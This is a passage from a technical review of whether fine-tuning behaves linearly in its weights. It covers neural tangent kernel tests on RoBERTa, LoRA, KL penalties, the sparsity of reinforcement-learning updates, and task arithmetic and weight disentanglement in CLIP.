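| MNLI (entailment) | 53.0 | 59.2 | 60.4 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 78.4 |
| TREC (question types) | 56.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 93.2 | 88.2 | 97.2 |

Malladi and colleagues concluded that the kernel could consistently match fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, where matching means reaching at least 90% of the fine-tuned score. Elsewhere they report that on 10 tasks the kernel came within 10% of fine-tuning at both 16 and 64 examples.

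More data narrowed the gap on TREC from 24 points to 9, but widened it on MNLI from 6 to 11 and on MRPC from less than 1 to more than 8. Alignment datasets are usually much larger than 512 examples per class, so the widening on MNLI and MRPC is a reason to be cautious about applying the few-shot results to them.

The kernel came much closer to matching fine-tuning when both used a prompt. With 64 examples per class and no prompt, the kernel fell 16 points short of fine-tuning on QQP, a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. With a prompt, the gap was 3 points. On a set of customer reviews with 16 examples per class, the gap was 19 points without a prompt and 0.1 with one.

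How well the kernel matched fine-tuning also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Malladi and colleagues removed the words "It was" and left only the blank, fine-tuning on SST-2 still reached 88.1%, but the kernel's accuracy dropped from 88.3% to 78.3%. Someone looking only at the fine-tuned model's accuracy would not have noticed that the kernel description had become worse.

### How strict were the criteria?

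Kernel regression can do well on a task even if fine-tuning works differently, so Malladi and colleagues also tested the two conditions directly. For linearization, they used post-hoc linearization and required the linearized model to achieve at least half of fine-tuning's improvement over the base model. For fixed features, they required the average relative change in the kernel's entries to be below 2. The next table illustrates the first criterion with accuracies after Adam fine-tuning with 64 examples per class.

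| Task | Base model | Linearized | Fine-tuned | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% |
| SST-5 (five-level sentiment) | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65% |
| QNLI (question and answer) | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% |

The tangent explanation fits SST-2 well. It also counts as fitting SST-5, although the linearized model misses more than a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. That gap would matter a great deal to anyone predicting the effect of scaling a task vector. On MNLI with 16 examples per class, the linearized model scored 43.6%, worse than the base model.

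The threshold for fixed features is looser still. If both weights in the two-weight network go from 1 to 1.7, the kernel nearly triples, from 2xx′ to 5.78xx′, but this relative change of 1.89 still passes. At x = 1, the linearized model predicts that the output rises from 1 to 2.4, while the real output rises to 2.89. The predicted change is 74% of the true change, which would pass an equivalent test of linearization. In practice, many tasks were well below the limit, including SST-2 at 0.39 with 16 examples.

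Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand for ease of presentation, and they urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. But those numbers are accuracies, which depend only on which class has the highest logit. A linearized model can predict the right class even when its logits are quite inaccurate, so none of the eight successes shows that the logits were linear.

### Tasks that left the regime

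Fine-tuning on TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to unnatural prompts. The TREC prompt adds only a colon, which gives the model little information about the task. The MNLI and SNLI prompts put "Maybe" between the two sentences, which makes the text ungrammatical. The QNLI prompt puts "Yes" or "No" after questions that often have neither as an answer. Many MPQA examples are phrases of one or two words, too short for a prompt designed to follow a full sentence.

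These explanations are plausible but mostly untested. Of the five tasks, only QNLI appeared in the experiments with alternative prompts. Entailment tasks in general also don't fit the theory well. The kernel performs poorly on MNLI and SNLI, even though the base model does much better than chance on them. On QNLI and RTE, another entailment task, the kernel often matches fine-tuning even though the base model is close to chance.

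MNLI, SNLI and QNLI passed the fixed-features test on nearly every training set but usually failed the linearization test. If the gradients stayed constant between the base and fine-tuned weights, the linearized model would be exact. So either the fixed-features threshold was too loose, or the gradients changed in ways that largely preserved their inner products. A stable kernel is therefore not enough to show that the model is linear.

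On AG News, a news-topic task, the kernel matched fine-tuning. Training with plain gradient descent showed kernel behaviour on most of the training sets, but training with Adam showed it on none. Malladi and colleagues think a very small learning rate would have solved the task within the kernel regime, but they chose the rate that gave the best accuracy, which was larger. Whether fine-tuning is linear can therefore depend on the training settings as well as on the model and task. The next section covers *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses regularization to keep the model in the linear regime.

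### Low-rank fine-tuning as a random projection

Many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a much smaller update. A layer that receives the vector u normally computes Wu. With LoRA it computes Wu + BAu, where A has k rows and starts out random, and B starts at zero. The number k is the rank.

Let d be the gradient of a logit with respect to the layer's output. For full fine-tuning, the layer contributes (d·d′)(u·u′) to the kernel between two inputs. With LoRA, the gradient for A is zero as long as B is zero, and the gradient for B gives a contribution of

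(d·d′)(Au·Au′)

The only difference is that A projects u and u′ onto k random directions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection approximately preserves inner products if k is large enough and the projection is scaled correctly. Malladi and colleagues conclude that LoRA leaves the kernel nearly unchanged.

The guarantee requires a LoRA rank of at least 20c⁴ log N/ε², where N is the number of training examples, ε is the tolerated error and c bounds the squared lengths of u and d. With 32 examples, c = 1 and a generous tolerance of 0.5, the rank must be at least 277. The paper's LoRA runs used rank 8, so the theorem does not explain why they worked. The full and LoRA kernels still performed similarly, with accuracies within one point on three sentiment tasks and within four points on three sentence-pair tasks.

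The result also requires full fine-tuning to show kernel behaviour. When it does, LoRA approximately preserves that behaviour, but the theorem gives no reason to expect LoRA to produce it when full fine-tuning does not.

### Measurements on generative models

Generative models are much larger than RoBERTa-base and produce text instead of filling in one blank. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the first-order expansion on Llama and GPT-J models with up to 34 billion weights, fine-tuned on random groups of three classification tasks. The expansion's error was below 1% with LoRA and with adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into the network. It was below 3% when the base weights were also stored at reduced precision. In three Llama models, the weights moved by less than 0.2% of the full model's norm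 on average.

These percentages make the linearized model look more accurate than it is, because Li and colleagues divide the error by the whole output rather than by the change due to fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves an output from 10 to 10.1, a linearized model that predicts no change is off by only 1%. They give better evidence by estimating the losses after fine-tuning to within 5%, using only gradients from the base model and 105 times less computation.

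Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA to judge the sentiment of financial news, and compared the kernel during training with the kernel at the start. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.99, although the kernel's overall size changed. They used an approximation to the kernel that takes less compute and ranked pairs of examples almost exactly as the standard kernel did.

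Cosine similarity ignores a kernel's size, which matters for linearity. When both weights in the two-weight network double, the new kernel has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the old one, but the linearized model's prediction is off by a quarter.

The same example shows that kernel regression can succeed where post-hoc linearization fails. If only the kernel's size changes, the outputs follow the path the original kernel predicts, but at a different speed. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this with an error term, which at a similarity of 0.99 is at most about 14% of the original kernel's norm times the size of the loss gradient at each moment. A stable kernel direction is useful for their purpose of choosing training data, but it doesn't show that a task vector's effect is proportional to its size.

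*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. The paper applies post-hoc linearization to released models and measures the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the real and linearized models, which would be zero if the probabilities were identical.

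| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Training | KL divergence | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 17.946 | 69.5% |
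| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.052 | 79.3% |

The linearized model fails completely for the two supervised models and comes close for all four reinforcement-learning models. The share of unchanged weights doesn't explain the difference, since it is higher for the supervised Klear model than for DeepScaleR, a reinforcement-learning model. The failures don't contradict the few-shot results on RoBERTa, because training a model to write long chains of reasoning is a much bigger change than teaching it to label film reviews.

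The small divergences are harder to interpret than the large ones. If reinforcement learning barely changes the model's probabilities, even the base model will have a small divergence from the fine-tuned one, so a small divergence for the linearized model is weak evidence that linearization works. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this baseline. A divergence of 0.042 is also not negligible. For a choice between two tokens, it is about the divergence between a 50–50 split and a 64–36 split. An average can also hide larger errors at the few tokens where training made the most difference.

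They also compared kernels before and after training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 256 examples. The relative changes clustered near zero after reinforcement learning and were much more spread out after supervised fine-tuning. Their reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the kernel's stability in this case. When they extended training on hard mathematics problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down, and the model gradually got worse at easy problems.

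*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) applies the NTK to reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty, which is closer to alignment training. The analysis recomputes the kernel at every step, so it needs each step to be small but doesn't need the features to stay fixed. It splits the kernel into a part that compares the final-layer features of two inputs and a part that depends on how those features change with the weights. The average cosine similarity between features from different inputs was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When features are this similar, rewarding a token in one context tends to raise its probability in others, which could explain why reinforcement learning makes outputs less diverse. The kernel describes single steps here, and the analysis leaves open whether one linear model could describe all of training.

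### What carries over to alignment training

None of these studies linearized a chat model after preference or safety training, which is a harder case than the RoBERTa tasks for several reasons. One is output length. Malladi and colleagues scored a single blank, whereas a chat model's answer may have hundreds of tokens, and the answer's log-probability is the sum of theirs. If the linearized model overestimates each token's log-probability by 0.01, its probability for a 500-token answer is too high by a factor of about 150.

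The theorem about natural tasks also doesn't cover direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alignment method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO loss depends on βm, where β is the strength of the KL penalty and m is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Training starts at m = 0, where the derivative of the loss with respect to m is −β/2 for every model, however good its answers already are. The output derivative therefore doesn't vanish as the model gets wider. The total change in m may also be large. With β = 0.1, the preference probability used in the loss reaches 90% only when m is about 22. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so DPO could still be nearly linear in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

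The accuracy of the linear approximation also depends on the choice of base weights. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the approximation fails between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its supervised version, but works far better between that version and the models trained from it with reinforcement learning. Similarly, an alignment delta that starts from an instruction-tuned model might stay close to the tangent regime even if the full difference between the pretrained model and the final chat model does not.

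## Does staying close to the starting weights keep a model linear?

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the weights of three Llama models by less than 0.2% of the models' norm on average. This doesn't establish that the models stayed in the tangent regime, because a short move keeps a network linear only if the Jacobian barely changes along the way, and the rate at which it changes differs between networks. For example, in the two-weight network f = a·b·x at x = 1, adding 1 to each weight raises the output by 3 if a = b = 1, and the linear prediction misses a third of that increase. If a = b = 100, the same move raises the output by 201, and the linear prediction misses about 0.5% of the increase.

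### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use "lazy training" for the case where a network and its linearized model follow nearly the same path until training stops. For squared loss, they expect this when

κ = ‖y − f₀‖ · ‖H‖ / ‖J‖² is much smaller than 1

Here y is the vector of targets, f₀ is the vector of the base model's outputs, and J and H are the Jacobian and second derivatives of the outputs at the base weights. To remove the error, the weights must move a distance of about ‖y − f₀‖/‖J‖. This move changes the Jacobian by about ‖H‖ times the distance, and dividing by ‖J‖ gives the relative change in the formula.

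In the two-weight network with a = b = 1 and x = 1, ‖J‖² is 2 and ‖H‖ is 1, so κ is half the error. For a target of 1.2, κ is 0.1, and fitting the target changes the gradient by about 10%. For a target of 3, κ is 1, and moving the weights to the linearized solution doubles the gradient.

Rescaling a model can make it lazy without making its formula less curved. Suppose the network is 100(a·b − 1)x, so its base output is 0, and the target at x = 1 is 1. Each weight then has to move by only 0.005, so κ is 0.005. Chizat and colleagues show that essentially any model becomes lazy in this way if its starting output is close to zero and the scale is large enough.

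Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their bound on the gap to the linearized model grows with the square of the number of training steps. They also found that image networks trained from scratch performed worse as training became lazier, so they doubt that lazy training explains the success of deep learning. That result doesn't directly apply to fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already has useful features.

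### Many tiny changes can add up to a long move

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, point out that whether a change in the weights is small depends on how one measures distance. The leading error of the linearized model is ½τᵀHτ, which depends on the Euclidean length of τ, not on the largest change to any single weight. In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, training moves each weight by an amount of order 1/√m, but the Euclidean distance doesn't shrink as m grows. The network approaches linearity because ‖H‖ shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

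That shrinkage depends on the architecture. Liu and colleagues prove that it doesn't happen if the network's output layer is nonlinear, and it generally doesn't happen if one layer is very narrow. For example, let u be the sum of m weights divided by √m, let the output be u², and start from u = 1. Adding 1/√m to every weight raises u to 2 and the output to 4, while the linear prediction is 3. With a million weights, each one moves by only 0.001, but the linear prediction is still off by 1.

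The same arithmetic applies to the 0.2% figure. A model with 8 billion weights of typical size 0.02 has a norm of about 1,800. A 0.2% change therefore moves the weights a distance of about 3.6, even though the typical weight changes by only 0.00004. Whether that distance is small enough for the model to stay close to linear depends on H, which the percentage doesn't take into account.

### A penalty on weight distance

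Zahra Rahimi Afzal and colleagues try to force fine-tuning into the tangent regime in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They add a penalty on squared distance to the training loss:

loss + (λ/2)‖τ‖²

In this section, λ is the strength of that penalty, not the coefficient for mixing outputs. The theorems assume squared loss and very small gradient steps. They also assume that, within a ball of radius r around the base weights, the outputs change by at most L and the Jacobian by at most M per unit of weight distance.

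Let E be the size of the base model's error on the training data. The data can push the weights away from the base at a speed of at most 2LE, while the penalty pulls them back at a speed of λ‖τ‖. This gives a bound on the distance after training time t:

‖τ‖ ≤ 2LE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

The distance therefore never exceeds 2LE/λ, whereas the bound without a penalty, 2LEt, keeps growing. Setting 2LE/λ equal to r gives the threshold λ0 = 2LE/r. A penalty at least this strong keeps the weights inside the ball where the assumptions hold, while a weaker one is guaranteed to do so only up to a certain time.

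The second bound concerns the gap between the outputs of the penalized network and those of the linearized model:

gap ≤ b(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ), where b = 2L²E(4ME/λ + 1)

The term with M comes from the changing Jacobian, and it shrinks as λ rises. The "+ 1" doesn't shrink, because the proof compares the penalized network with a linearized model trained without the penalty. A strong penalty keeps the network's weights near their starting values while the linearized model still fits the data.

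The effect appears even in an exactly linear model. Suppose the output is a single weight w, with a base value of 0 and a target of 1. Training ends at w = 1 without a penalty, at 0.5 with λ = 2, and at 0.04 with λ = 50. The final gap grows from 0 to 0.96 as the penalty gets stronger, although the model has no curvature.

The bound is also too loose to cover a full training run. Neither model's error ever exceeds E, so the gap can't exceed 2E. With a strong penalty, the bound passes 2E by about t = 1/L². At that point the linearized model still has more than 13% of its initial error, even in the part it learns fastest.

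### What the experiments found

Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base, the 125-million-weight model that Malladi and colleagues also used, with LoRA of rank 8. The tasks were CoLA, judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and SST-2, the film reviews. They used cross-entropy loss and a version of Adam, neither of which the theorems cover. They also applied the penalty only when moving further from the base weights would have raised the loss. The table shows five of their eight penalty strengths.

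| Task | λ | Weight distance | Output gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.7 |
| CoLA | 0.1 | 0.822 | 1.28 | 80.2 |
| CoLA | 1 | 0.615 | 1.27 | 80.2 |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.6 |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.6 |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.519 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| SST-2 | 1 | 0.520 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.336 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
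| SST-2 | 50 | 0.292 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

The penalty clearly controls weight distance, and accuracy holds up until λ reaches 50. The penalty affects linearity much less. On CoLA, the strongest penalty cuts the distance by 71% but the gap by only 28%. If the gap were mainly the second-order error ½τᵀHτ, it should have fallen by more than 90%. On SST-2, setting λ to 0.1 reduces the distance by more than a third, but the gap rises by a fifth. At λ = 10, the distance is 87% below its unpenalized value, while the gap is only 17% below.

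Part of the explanation may be that the gap is between two models whose weights were trained separately. Post-hoc linearization would have tested more directly whether these networks were linear. The appendix's smoothness check also can't supply a value for λ0, because it measures how fast outputs change between different inputs, while the theorems depend on how fast outputs change with the weights.

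The other evidence for the title's claim is that the NTK helps predict how well fine-tuning will go. Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel's condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, before training. When they trained the same layers on four datasets, results were generally better where the condition number was lower, but those datasets differ in difficulty for many other reasons. On the Yelp review dataset, the condition number ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which weights they trained, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. Afzal and colleagues attribute such mismatches to differences in the number and type of trainable weights.

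These results support the claim that an explicit penalty can bring small-scale fine-tuning somewhat closer to a linearized model with little loss of accuracy, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. Afzal and colleagues write that their linearity analysis covers only fine-tuning with an explicit penalty. In additional runs on two small generative models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, they tested the condition number but not the gap.

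### What a KL penalty constrains

Alignment training usually penalizes a different kind of distance. A KL penalty compares output probabilities, and a Taylor expansion shows how it depends on the weights. Let p₀(v) be the base model's probability for token v, and let g be the gradient of log p₀(v) with respect to the weights. Then, with v drawn from the base model,

KL(p₀ ‖ p_τ) = −E[log p_τ(v) − log p₀(v)] ≈ −E[g]ᵀτ − ½τᵀE[∇² log p₀(v)]τ

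The first term is zero because the probabilities must always sum to one. Differentiating that constraint a second time shows that E[∇² log p₀(v)] = −E[ggᵀ]. This leaves

KL ≈ ½τᵀFτ, where F = E[ggᵀ]

F is the Fisher matrix, averaged over the training prompts. Swapping the two models in the KL divergence gives the same result to this order. A penalty on weight distance has the same form, but with the identity matrix in place of F, so it penalizes weight changes of the same size equally in every direction.

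The quantity ½τᵀFτ is half the variance of the logit changes J(x)τ, with each token weighted by its base probability. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change this value. Raising only one token's logit by 1 gives a value over a hundred times smaller if the token's base probability is 0.1% than if it is 50%.

If J(x)τ is zero on every training prompt, then τᵀFτ is also zero, however long τ is. For a more extreme case, suppose the two-weight network outputs the log-odds between two answers, and its weights move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). The product a·b is still 1, so every output is unchanged and the KL divergence is exactly zero. But the weights have moved a distance of about 9, and the linearized model predicts an output of 9.1 at x = 1 instead of 1. Even a KL divergence of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the tangent approximation is accurate.

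Ordinary training is unlikely to end up at such a point, because a direction that has no effect on the training outputs also receives no gradient from the reward. The KL penalty does nothing to prevent it. Adam weakens the protection that comes from having no gradient, since it can move a weight with a tiny gradient about as far as any other. Because F covers only the training prompts, a direction with little KL penalty may still strongly affect outputs on other prompts. A later section covers what this can do to safety training.

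*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which a KL limit does bound the weight change: τᵀFτ must be at least μ‖τ‖² in every direction the update can take. A training step with KL divergence at most D then has length at most about √(2D/μ). For D = 0.01, this bound is about 0.14 if μ = 1 but about 141 if μ = 10⁻⁶. It covers only a single step, so the total change over many steps can be larger.

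Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to move weights in low-curvature directions, where changes disturb the model's behaviour less. They found signs of this in two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on human preferences, one with DPO and one with a related method, SimPO. The singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed, and their main directions rotated only slightly. These results don't necessarily support the tangent explanation, because low curvature here means a small effect on the loss or the KL divergence, not small second derivatives of the logits. If an update makes J(x)τ small, the neglected term ½τᵀHτ can become a larger share of the total change.

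### Weight distance and output distance in practice

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two kinds of distance as predictors of forgetting. They pretrained a small network on images of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. A quadratic function of the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The sum of absolute weight changes explained 34%, and large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting.

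They also tried a weight distance that used the Fisher matrix, computed on the old task's inputs, and it explained 58%. If ½τᵀFτ had been accurate, this distance would have tracked how far the outputs on the old task had moved, so it should have predicted forgetting well. The weights may have moved too far for the quadratic formula to hold, but an imprecise estimate of F could also explain the result.

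KL divergence has a smaller advantage in language models, where Shenfeld and colleagues report that it explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and losses on other tasks, which means KL explained about 27% of the variation in those losses.

### How large and how sparse are alignment updates?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning or preference training. Depending on the model, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged to within 0.00001. The figure was 81% for an 8-billion-weight Tulu 3 model trained with DPO and 95% for the 70-billion-weight version. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

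The KL penalty doesn't seem to be what leaves most weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning, and 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The data mattered much more. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged. DPO on answers unlike those the model already tended to produce left only about 7% unchanged, so an alignment delta is not always sparse.

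Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Most language models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format precise to two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 is rounded away. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives 3 × 10⁻⁶ as a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning. Adam moves a weight by about that much per step, so it would take roughly 20 steps in the same direction to produce a change visible in bfloat16. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the sparsity disappeared and the model performed just as well.

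Zhu and colleagues corrected for the way bfloat16 rounding depends on a weight's size and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised training. They think rounding only makes a real pattern more visible, because five runs from the same base model on different data changed many of the same weights. The overlap between runs was about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

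Their table also casts doubt on a number in the previous section. Nguyen and colleagues listed 69.5% of weights as unchanged in the supervised Klear model, for which linearization failed. Zhu and colleagues give 0.6% for that model and 69.5% for the reinforcement-learning model trained from it. If they are right, sparsity and linearity coincide in all six of Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons.

That still wouldn't make sparsity the reason for linearity, because the error ½τᵀHτ depends on how the changed weights interact, not on how many there are. The two-weight network's output is exactly linear at any distance if only a changes, but not if both a and b change, even if a billion other weights stay fixed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sparse changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, so interactions between layers are hard to avoid in practice. If a signal passes through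 32 layers that each multiply it by 1, raising every factor by 5% multiplies the output by about 4.8, while the linear prediction is 2.6. Real transformers add each layer's result to a running total, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a practical counterexample in *Sparsity Curse*. They merged two 7-billion-weight models trained by reinforcement learning and tested the result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every standard merging method they tried produced a model that scored below the average of the two originals, whereas merging two supervised models raised accuracy. The reinforcement-learning merges lost accuracy even though the updates were sparse and, within each layer, nearly at right angles to each other. In the tangent regime, averaging the weights would have the same effect as averaging the logits, which seldom makes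 two good models much worse.

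## Does linearity explain why task vectors can be added?

Some merged models keep nearly all of the accuracy of the fine-tuned models they combine. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image-classification tasks and added pairs of the resulting task vectors to the base weights. On average, the merged models kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the two fine-tuned models they replaced. The best model with all eight task vectors kept 91.2%.

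One explanation is that fine-tuning is linear, since the effects of task vectors add exactly in the linearized model. The idea comes from work by Wortsman, Ilharco and others on blending CLIP's weights with those of its fine-tuned versions. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) points out that blending every layer of two networks typically gives an accuracy no better than that of a random network. But models on the line between CLIP and its fine-tuned version stayed accurate, which near-linearity would explain.

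Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the hypothesis on CLIP and rejected it. They proposed weight disentanglement instead, which is now the main rival account.

### The post-hoc linearization test

They used three versions of CLIP's image encoder: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, the largest. The eight tasks were the same as before: recognizing car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday scenes and two kinds of satellite image. They fine-tuned each encoder on each task for 2,000 steps and kept the classification layer, which CLIP's text encoder builds from descriptions of the classes, frozen.

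They then put each task vector into the linearized model and measured its accuracy on the same task. This requires computing J(x)τ for every test image. Standard software can do this without building the Jacobian itself, which would have a column for every weight. The linearized model then runs about two or three times slower than the real one.

The linearized models were clearly less accurate than the real ones for all three encoders, so fine-tuning had not stayed in the tangent regime. But linearity could still explain why task vectors can be added, because the nonlinear part of the network might affect accuracy on single tasks without affecting how task vectors combine.

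Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore repeated the addition and subtraction experiments in the linearized model. For addition, they summed all eight task vectors and averaged the accuracy over the tasks. For subtraction, they subtracted one task vector at a time and measured how much accuracy the model lost on that task, while requiring it to keep 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet. They used held-out data to choose α from 21 values between 0 and 1, separately for the real and linearized models. All figures in the table are percentages.

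| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, average over the eight tasks | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Addition, real network | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Addition, linearized | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Addition, real network, normalized | 76.5 | 80.0 | 88.8 |
| Addition, linearized, normalized | 81.9 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Accuracy left after subtraction, real network | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
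| Accuracy left after subtraction, linearized | 14.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 |

Normalized accuracy is the combined model's accuracy on each task divided by the accuracy of a model with only that task's vector added, averaged over the tasks.

The absolute accuracies count against the linear hypothesis. Adding the eight vectors to the real ViT-B/32 raises its accuracy by 23 points, while adding them to its linearization raises it by less than 9. Most of the benefit of addition therefore depends on the nonlinear part of the network. The linearized model recovers more of the gain in the larger encoder, about half.

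How badly the hypothesis fails depends on the standard. Malladi and colleagues counted a language model as linear if its linearization achieved at least half of fine-tuning's improvement on a single task. Dividing the absolute accuracies in the table by the normalized ones gives a rough single-task average of 93% for the real ViT-B/32 and 70% for its linearization. By that estimate, the linearized ViT-B/32 achieves close to half of the improvement, and the linearized ViT-L/14 achieves more than half. CLIP and RoBERTa may therefore differ less than the two papers' conclusions suggest.

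However, the linearized models have higher normalized accuracies and better subtraction results. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that task vectors interfere with each other less in these models. If so, linearity helps a network keep tasks separate, which a network can do poorly even if it performs well on each task.

The normalized accuracies are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Task vectors that did nothing would get a normalized score of 100%, because adding them together wouldn't reduce accuracy. A fairer measure is the share of the single-task improvement that remains after the vectors are added. By the same rough estimate, this is about 51% in the real ViT-B/32 and 41% in the linearized one.

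The subtraction results are more convincing because both models start from the same base accuracy. With ViT-B/32, the linearized model forgets more of the target task, falling to 14.8% accuracy compared with 24.0% for the nonlinear model. Both lose about the same amount of accuracy on ImageNet, ending at 60.3% and 60.7% respectively.

### What weight disentanglement requires

Suppose each task t has its own set of inputs, and the sets don't overlap. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say that a network has the task-arithmetic property if, for a given range of coefficients,

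f(x; θ0 + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ0 + αᵢτᵢ) when x belongs to task i

f(x; θ0 + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ0) when x belongs to none of the tasks

On a picture of a traffic sign, for example, the model with all eight task vectors must give the same output as the model with only the traffic-sign vector.

They define weight disentanglement as the ability to write the network as a sum of separate parts:

f(x; θ0 + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = g₀(x) + Σₜ gₜ(x; αₜτₜ)

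Each gₜ must be zero outside its own task's inputs, and g₀ must be zero on every task's inputs.

The two definitions are equivalent. If the network has such a decomposition, every part except gᵢ is zero on an input from task i. The output depends only on αᵢ, so setting the other coefficients to zero doesn't change it. On an input from no task, only g₀ is left, and g₀ doesn't depend on any coefficient. Conversely, on inputs from task t, let gₜ be the model's output with only τₜ added, and let gₜ be zero on all other inputs. Let g₀ be the base model's output on inputs outside all the tasks, and zero on the tasks' inputs.

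As the first section noted, gₜ need not be linear in αₜ. Its example was a network that returns a² on one task and b² on another. If a and b both start at 1, and the first task's vector adds 1 to a while the second's adds 1 to b, the output on the first task rises from 1 to 4 whether or not b changes, while the linear prediction is 3.

A second-order expansion makes the difference between the two accounts precise. Take an input from the first task, and let H be the second derivatives of one logit. The change in that logit is approximately

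α₁Jτ₁ + α₂Jτ₂ + ½α₁²τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½α₂²τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + α₁α₂τ₁ᵀHτ₂

| Term, on a first-task input | Tangent account | Weight disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Jτ₁, the first vector's slope | unrestricted | unrestricted |
| Jτ₂, the second vector's slope | unrestricted | must be zero |
| τ₁ᵀHτ₁, the first vector's curvature | must be near zero | unrestricted |
| τ₂ᵀHτ₂, the second vector's curvature | must be near zero | must be zero |
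| τ₁ᵀHτ₂, the interaction | must be near zero | must be zero |

The tangent account and disentanglement both rule out interaction between task vectors. The tangent account also describes how a task vector affects the model on its own task, whereas disentanglement describes only its effect on other tasks. In a disentangled model, the effect of a task vector's mixing coefficient on that vector's task can therefore be hard to predict.

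### Measuring the interference

Real networks are at best approximately disentangled, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a pair of tasks departs from the ideal. Their disentanglement error is

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ E[dist(f(x; θ0 + αₜτₜ), f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))]

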